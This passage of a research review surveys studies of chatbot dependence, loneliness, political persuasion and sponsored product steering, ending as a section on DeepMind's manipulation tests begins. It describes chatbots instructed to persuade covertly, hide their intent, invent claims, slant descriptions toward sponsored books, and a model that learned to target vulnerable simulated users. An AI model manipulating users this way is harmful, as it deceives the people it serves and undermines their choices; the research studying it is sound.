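OpenAI also studied ChatGPT use outside the laboratory. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. Even among some 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given sign. Roughly the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

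Over the following weeks, most of these users showed such signs about as often as before or less often, but a small group showed them more often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increase. If dependence is concentrated in so few people, an average over a thousand volunteers could look reassuring even while some of them got worse.

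### Replika against word games

To learn whether chatbots are more habit-forming than other pastimes, researchers have to compare them with another pastime, not just with other chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for 10 minutes a day over three weeks.

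The groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. This is the best evidence against the idea that a companion chatbot is addictive to everyone who tries it. But the participants had not sought a companion, and someone who downloads Replika after a bereavement may react differently. Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start saw more human qualities in the chatbot, and those who saw more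 of these qualities reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones, though these are correlations.

### Why studies of loneliness disagree

De Freitas and colleagues, who ran the goodbye experiment, found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Most trials that ran for weeks have not found a lasting benefit.

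In a two-week trial, 296 first-term university students each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about 9%.

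In the longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year, without assigning them to groups. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not clearly predict later disconnection.

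| Study | Length | What it compared | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 2 weeks | Chatbot, journal or fellow student | Fell only with the fellow student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No detectable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | The same ChatGPT users before and after | Fell slightly |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or formal chatbot | No detectable difference in social health |
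| Folk and Dunn | 1 year | People's own changes in use | Rose with use on one measure of two |

Much of the disagreement arises because studies make different comparisons. A chatbot can make someone feel better than she did ten minutes ago without making her less lonely next month. It can also help more than doing nothing but less than talking to a stranger. The experiment that blocked AI assistants for two weeks fits this account, since its participants became less lonely and some took their questions to friends and colleagues instead.

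Studies of people who already use AI companions tend to report the worst outcomes. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion in the first place, so some of this gap would exist even if the chatbot had no effect. Dunn thinks the influence runs both ways, and says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that turning to AI for companionship may itself make loneliness worse. Her results are consistent with that, but the broader measure gives it little support.

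### Measuring dependence on a chatbot

Researchers adapted most scales of chatbot dependence from older ones for substances, smartphones or social media. Many draw on six components of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, stopping feels bad, they need more of it for the same effect, it changes their mood, it conflicts with the rest of their life, and they relapse after cutting down. Shen and colleagues also used these components to interpret their Reddit entries. Separation distress in the British trial captures at most one of the six, feeling bad when stopping. Critics of the word "addiction" ask for evidence that chatting has damaged people's work or relationships, and none of the trials established this.

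A single score for "problematic use" can also combine different kinds of user. Someone who uses a chatbot all day to work faster may get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness, according to *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026).

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, checked existing dependence scales against whether users say they feel dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 said they felt dependent. Yet on average these 74 disagreed with the statements on the scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible.

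Users who felt dependent on chatbots described turning to one first for almost everything, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotional problems, which differs from what the scales mean by dependence. One programmer, who was spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it, had noticed their coding skills starting to fade. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship-related reasons, so the scales may still work for people who are in love with one. People who felt dependent also agreed with several of the scales' statements more than others did, so the scales still partly separated the two groups. A cut-off borrowed from addiction research could therefore miss most of the users who feel dependent, even if the scale ranks them correctly.

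Milton and colleagues found that the young adults who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week, but found no clear difference in session length. Someone who asks a chatbot thirty quick questions a day and no longer makes a decision without it would never see a reminder to take a break after an hour.

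## How far conversation with a chatbot changes beliefs

Researchers have studied how chatbots change beliefs mainly by measuring political opinions. They ask people how strongly they agree with a policy, have them chat with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. One conversation often shifts their answers by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. It is much less clear whether chatbots have a similar effect in ordinary use, where people choose what to talk about.

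### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

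People changed their views more after a conversation with GPT-4o (about 9 points) than after reading a 200-word message it wrote (6.1 points). Roughly 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Even the written message's effect is notable, because political opinions are often hard to shift. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that AI-written messages changed views on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

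Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than later training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size and came out less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning them on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. Adding a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, worked better. At each turn, the software drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, and that of commercial models by about 0.6 points, from 9.8. It also made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the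 older GPT-4o, so an organisation doesn't need a leading company's best model to run a persuasive chatbot. A company can use the same method to make a chatbot more flattering by scoring drafts for approval instead.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques from psychology and campaigning did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

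Hackenburg and colleagues think much of this is explained by information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

This is strong evidence, but the researchers randomly assigned instructions and training methods, not the number of claims. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) later gave the same kind of instruction to seven newer models and found no overall benefit from emphasising facts. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11. In their transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no clear link to persuasion,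 while urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had a strong one. Telling a model to concentrate on facts may sometimes displace other tactics that persuade people. Their study covered only two issues, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, which covered 707.

The models were also less accurate when they made more claims. Overall, 81% of the claims in the British experiments were accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

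The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

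### Voters in three countries

Candidates are a harder test of persuasion than policies, because many voters already have firm opinions of them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. Afterwards, the ratings of the groups whose chatbots had supported different candidates differed by 2.9 points in the United States and about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Each figure combines the effects of persuasion in both directions, so it can't be compared directly with the shifts in the British experiments.

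American voters moved most when the conversation was about policy. According to Science in Poland, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in these conversations, and the one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. Bailey and Torres (2025) write in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the larger shift was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, according to the journal's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

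Americans' views may have shifted less because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those who heard a chatbot argue for the measure ended up almost 23 points more favourable than those who heard one argue against it.

People's preferences can shift without changing their votes. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the chatbots mostly changed how warmly people felt about the candidate they opposed. This describes the American results better than the Canadian ones. The share of people who intended to vote for Harris was only 3 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot than with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the corresponding differences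 were 8 points for Mark Carney and 10 for Pierre Poilievre.

Facts mattered here too, since telling the chatbot not to use them cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le object that forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, which would make facts seem more important than they are. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

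### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, without knowing whether a person or an AI was replying. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers, members of the public, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how much each group changed people's views compared with a neutral chat.

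| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

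The AI normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the test can't show which mattered. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of words did. On this evidence, the AI could fit more arguments into the conversation than a coached debater could, but its arguments were no better.

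The text format also favored the AI. Canvassers and debaters normally speak to people, but here they had to type every message and couldn't paste in prepared text. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few people would listen for that long after every remark, so the AI's lead might be smaller in speech. However, political campaigns send huge numbers of text messages, and some reportedly use AI to answer replies.

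In a separate experiment, the AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

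### What adapting to the person adds

People often worry that a chatbot will persuade them by knowing them too well. It could tailor its arguments to their age or personality, answer the objections they raise, or remember what they said last month. It could also draw on what has worked with thousands of other people. The evidence is much better for some of these abilities than for others.

#### Tailoring to a profile

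Experiments on tailoring messages to the reader seem to contradict one another. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that messages written by ChatGPT were more influential when they suited the reader's psychological profile. They measured influence partly by readers' own ratings of the messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, warn that people's judgments of how persuasive a message is rarely match how much it changes minds.

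Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured 900 people's opinions before and after a short debate with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked the details (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. The 81% combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of personalisation. Dividing the odds ratio with details (1.81) by the one without (1.22) suggests that personalisation alone raised the odds by about half.

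*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 3,700 Americans. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's traits and beliefs shifted their views about as much as a generic message did, usually by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. In Hackenburg and Tappin's much larger study, telling the model about the user, or training it on such information, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

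These findings conflict less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43. Salvi and colleagues ran so few debates that the true gain could be much smaller than their estimate, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Their format was also unusual in that participants had to defend an assigned position and GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at a time. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only a few.

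#### Answering objections

The gain from conversation is larger, about 3 points over a written message in the British experiments, but part of it may arise because a chatbot that talks for nine minutes can make many more claims than fit in a 200-word message. To isolate the benefit of answering objections, researchers would need to compare a chatbot that answers them with one that makes as many claims but ignores what the user says. Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn conversation persuaded no better than a single message, perhaps because their conversations were short.

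Answering objections may also make a chatbot less persuasive. In 4,790 transcripts that Chen, Kalla and Le analysed, people changed their views less when the chatbot challenged or rebutted them more. This may only be because stubborn people attract more rebuttals.

#### Memory and learning from other users

None of these experiments isolated the effect of long-term memory on political persuasion. In the four-week British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, memory made little difference to how engaging or likeable people found the chatbots. A chatbot that remembers a user's values might still be better at persuading that user.

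Learning from conversations with other users does make chatbots more persuasive. The model that chose among 12 replies used results from tens of thousands of earlier conversations, and it added more to the persuasiveness of open models than any method of tailoring. This resembles an A/B test that runs at every turn of the conversation. A company can combine this approach with tailoring, because a model can learn which methods work on which people. One model learned to single out vulnerable simulated users. But training for persuasion requires a measure of belief change, which the researchers got by surveying people before and after the conversation. Companies usually record clicks and approval instead, and training on those rewards different behaviour.

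### Eight weeks of covert argument

Everyone in the experiments so far had agreed to discuss a particular topic. A company that wanted to secretly change its users' politics would have to wait for politics to come up, or bring it up and risk being discovered. In May 2025, X's chatbot Grok began conspicuously inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball.

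For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features. The participants were 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally and at most once in a conversation. This continued for eight weeks, at the end of which another group, who had used the unmodified chatbot, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

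The table shows the main results and a side experiment in which participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it.

| Form of persuasion | Shift in views (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks: everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Covert, over eight weeks: estimate for people it reached | 0.068 |
| Covert, in a conversation on a set topic (social media) | 0.168 |
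| Open, in one conversation | 0.36 |

If the vote had been on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have gained about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and the open conversation would have gained 21.

The covert campaign struggled partly because few conversations offered a chance to bring up basic income. Only about 3.4% of conversations mentioned it, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers hadn't added an economic news story and suggested topics after five weeks. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more chances to raise the subject encountered the argument more than twice as often, but their views changed no more than other people's.

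Timing accounts for some of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old. Among users whose conversation had offered an opening for a covert mention in the day before the final survey, the shift was 0.099. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the British experiments, about 0.14 of the original 0.36 would remain after a month, which is four times the covert effect instead of ten.

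The campaign did not measurably change users' trust in the service or their use of it. However, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The side experiment suggests that secrecy itself was not the obstacle. Once people were discussing the topic, a hidden slant shifted their views, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) found a similar effect with writing assistants. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned that way, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. In ordinary use, a slanted writing assistant doesn't have to steer the user to a topic,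 because she has already chosen it, and she may adopt the assistant's sentences as her own. In both studies, however, the researchers chose the topic.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a subject on which views should be easy to change, since few Americans hold firm ones and it relates to everyday matters such as jobs and money. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But the experiment left out several things a determined company could do, such as training the model to persuade, favouring certain sources when users ask about a candidate, or tilting the model's answers on many subjects over several years. A broad tilt would have far more chances to influence users than a tilt on one policy, though outside auditors could detect it by putting the same questions to the chatbot repeatedly.

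### Whether anyone would choose to listen

A campaign that uses its own chatbot openly also has to get voters to agree to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. In their survey experiment, a conversation about college fees for undocumented immigrants had raised support for the policy by about 5 percentage points five weeks later. At that rate, persuading one more person takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Paying people to talk, or recruiting them from a survey panel, lowered the cost per person persuaded to about $50.

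The researchers estimated that YouTube advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, more than the chatbot. But this comparison assumes that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

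Finding enough people willing to talk to a chatbot is a bigger obstacle than cost. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. Chatbots have since become more persuasive. In the 2026 study by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. A more persuasive chatbot lowers the cost per persuaded voter but doesn't make more people click on the advertisement.

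General assistants already have the users, but those users rarely ask about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. Politics, policy and social issues came up in nearly 6%, so a chatbot with a broad political slant would have many more opportunities to influence users. People who raise politics also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

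The objection is weaker where a chatbot can approach people first. A campaign text message arrives uninvited, as does a political post in the feed of someone who opened the app to see her friends. Seven weeks of using X's algorithmic feed shifted opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of the covert chatbot. The two experiments measured different opinions at different times, but a feed is better at reaching people who aren't looking for politics.

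### Whether persuasion by facts is manipulation

A chatbot that changes minds by supplying facts seems to do the opposite of manipulating people, because it gives them reasons they can check. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, similar conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. But chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so persuasion by chatbot doesn't guarantee that people end up closer to the truth.

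People in the contest with debaters were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were also about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. These findings weaken the case for calling this rational persuasion, although newspaper readers and jurors also have to take many facts on trust.

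It also matters why more claims persuade more people. The chatbot comes close to bypassing people's reason if they treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is on it, but not if each claim adds a little evidence or a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to them. Hackenburg and Wagner's data can't separate these explanations. Their follow-up offers some evidence against the first, because opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

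Software that picks whichever of 12 replies will change the listener's mind the most is probably manipulative by Klenk's definition, even when every claim is true. The covert chatbot in the American field experiment meets the definition that Susser and colleagues use, but the chatbots in the election experiments probably don't, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

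False claims are deception only if someone intends them to mislead. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, point out that chatbots can spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A campaign that knows this and uses the chatbot anyway is at least reckless, and on Baron's view recklessness is enough for manipulation.

Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Telling people the chatbot is biased seems to work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased were harder to persuade. However, ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions about economics in that experiment,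 so the suspicion that protects people from propaganda also made them more resistant to the view most economists hold.

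## How chatbots steer purchases, investments and health choices

People who want to buy something often ask a chatbot for advice, which gives companies plenty of opportunities to influence their purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. A chatbot's political slant, by contrast, can influence users only when they bring up politics.

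### How a seller's interest enters a conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a quiet hotel in Lisbon, and a hotel chain pays the chatbot's operator for each booking. Forty hotels might suit her, but the chatbot will name only about five. If it includes the chain's hotel, it leaves out another that she may never hear of. It can write an enthusiastic paragraph about the chain's hotel and one plain sentence about each of the others, or warn her that some guests find a rival's rooms small. It can leave out that the chain's hotel is on a busy road. It can also time its suggestions, for example by proposing a weekend away when she mentions that work has exhausted her.

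A chatbot can steer a user's choices without making a false statement. A search engine also selects and ranks hotels, but the user can scroll past the advertisements and read each hotel's own description. A chatbot both selects the options and describes them, so the user has less to check its advice against.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 1998 Google's founders warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of consumers", as quoted in Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*. Google has since built an advertising business worth $265 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In January 2026 Google showed ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, but not in its Gemini chatbot app. Anthropic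 was keeping its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT shows them to adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. Free users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages and giving up some tools, such as image generation.

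EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI selects an ad. Software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then uses both to find possible matches. A language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. An auction then determines which ad appears and its price, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test in which several advertisers can share one placement. They bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only slightly more than the next-highest bid.

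OpenAI's main promise is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements run on separate systems and advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses". ChatGPT shows labelled advertisements below its reply. OpenAI also promises not to share conversations with advertisers, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and not to place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

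If OpenAI keeps its main promise, a hotel chain can't buy a better description in the answer. But it can still pay for its advertisement to appear while the user is deciding where to stay. OpenAI can also use her past chats and ChatGPT's memory of her to choose the advertisement, unless she turns personalisation off. The rule about health limits which conversations can carry advertisements more than which products can be advertised. Some health companies can advertise, so an advertisement for a weight-loss programme might appear below a recipe.

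In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that when several advertisers were competing, users would see the most relevant ad first. The current help page now also lists advertisers' bids as a ranking factor. Outsiders can't inspect the systems to check that answers are independent of advertising, but they could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the replies. OpenAI reported in March that consumer trust had not fallen, based on its own measures.

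In September, OpenAI began testing an ad format called Sponsored Agents with selected American advertisers. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with a chatbot that the business sponsors (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the original one and from ChatGPT's own answers. But the user is still asking a seller's chatbot for advice, and she may trust it more than she should because it appears inside a product she already relies on.

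### Choosing a book with a persuasive chatbot

In two experiments in early 2026, Salvi and colleagues measured how far a chatbot can steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so the sponsored books should have suited readers as well as the others. Someone who chose without regard to sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

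One group used a search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that looked up five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These four groups differed only in the chatbot's instructions and what participants knew about the sponsorship.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
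|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to a neutral chatbot made little difference, and the 4-point gap could have been due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by another 34 points. The five models did not clearly differ, so a seller would not need a particular company's model to get this effect.

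Given these results, OpenAI's separation of advertisements from answers looks worthwhile. An advertisement with a neutral introduction, placed below an independent answer, is more like the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first than the persuasive chatbot. A Sponsored Agent that argues for its own products would be more like the persuasive chatbot with labels, though users would at least know whose chatbot they were using.

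### How the chatbot sold the books

The persuasive chatbot highly praised nearly all the sponsored books and wrote 67 more words about each than about the other books. It also connected the sponsored books to the reader's tastes more often. It rarely made outright false claims, such as inventing an award, but it much more often made claims it could not have verified from the catalogue, such as that critics had praised a book.

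The tactics most strongly linked to readers choosing a sponsored book were those that made ordinary books sound worse. The chatbot added caveats and warnings to ordinary books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave ordinary books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. But the chatbot adapted its tactics to each reader, so the link does not prove that the tactics caused the choice. The chatbot may have said more about a sponsored book because the reader already seemed interested in it.

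When the chatbot had to hide its intent, it stopped giving most of the other books perfunctory descriptions and tailored its pitch less. It also became less persuasive. It won over an extra 14% of readers compared with the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, while the openly promotional version won over an extra 34%. A seller who wants to stay undetected may have to accept fewer sales, although even the version that hid its intent did much better than the search page.

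Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias scoring zero. With the concealed version, about 15% of participants reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. The score for that version is therefore low mainly because most participants noticed no bias.

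### Why labels did little

More than half of the participants who saw the "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book, even though they had also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the labels may still have had an effect. Judging by the published standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

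Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising. This would also explain why the detection score was only 35% when the answers were on the screen, since someone can see that a book is sponsored and still believe the chatbot recommended it honestly.

A label also covers only part of what the chatbot did. On a search page, readers can see from the label why a product is at the top. In the chat, the label marked the sponsored book, but readers couldn't tell from it that the chatbot had slanted its descriptions of the other four. A warning that the seller's interests had affected every description might be more useful, though the experiment did not test one. Salvi and colleagues propose keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals and having auditors inspect the instructions that companies give their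 chatbots.

### What readers thought their choice was worth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had convinced people, because those who had only been pressured should have been more likely to take the money.

The result may also reflect how little participants cared about the books. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book. Readers who had barely formed a preference would be easy to steer and would have little reason to regret their choice. The catalogue also came from lists of the decade's best books, so the chatbot mostly moved people from one well-liked book to another.

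The researchers then revealed the sponsorship and let people choose again. In all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their books. In the search group it fell by only 1 point, which could have been chance. The 5-point drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so some of them apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

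### DeepMind's tests on money, health and policy

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on subjects that could matter more than the choice of a novel. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. About a third talked to a model instructed to be manipulative, a third to a model given only a covert goal, and the rest read one-sided arguments on flip cards.

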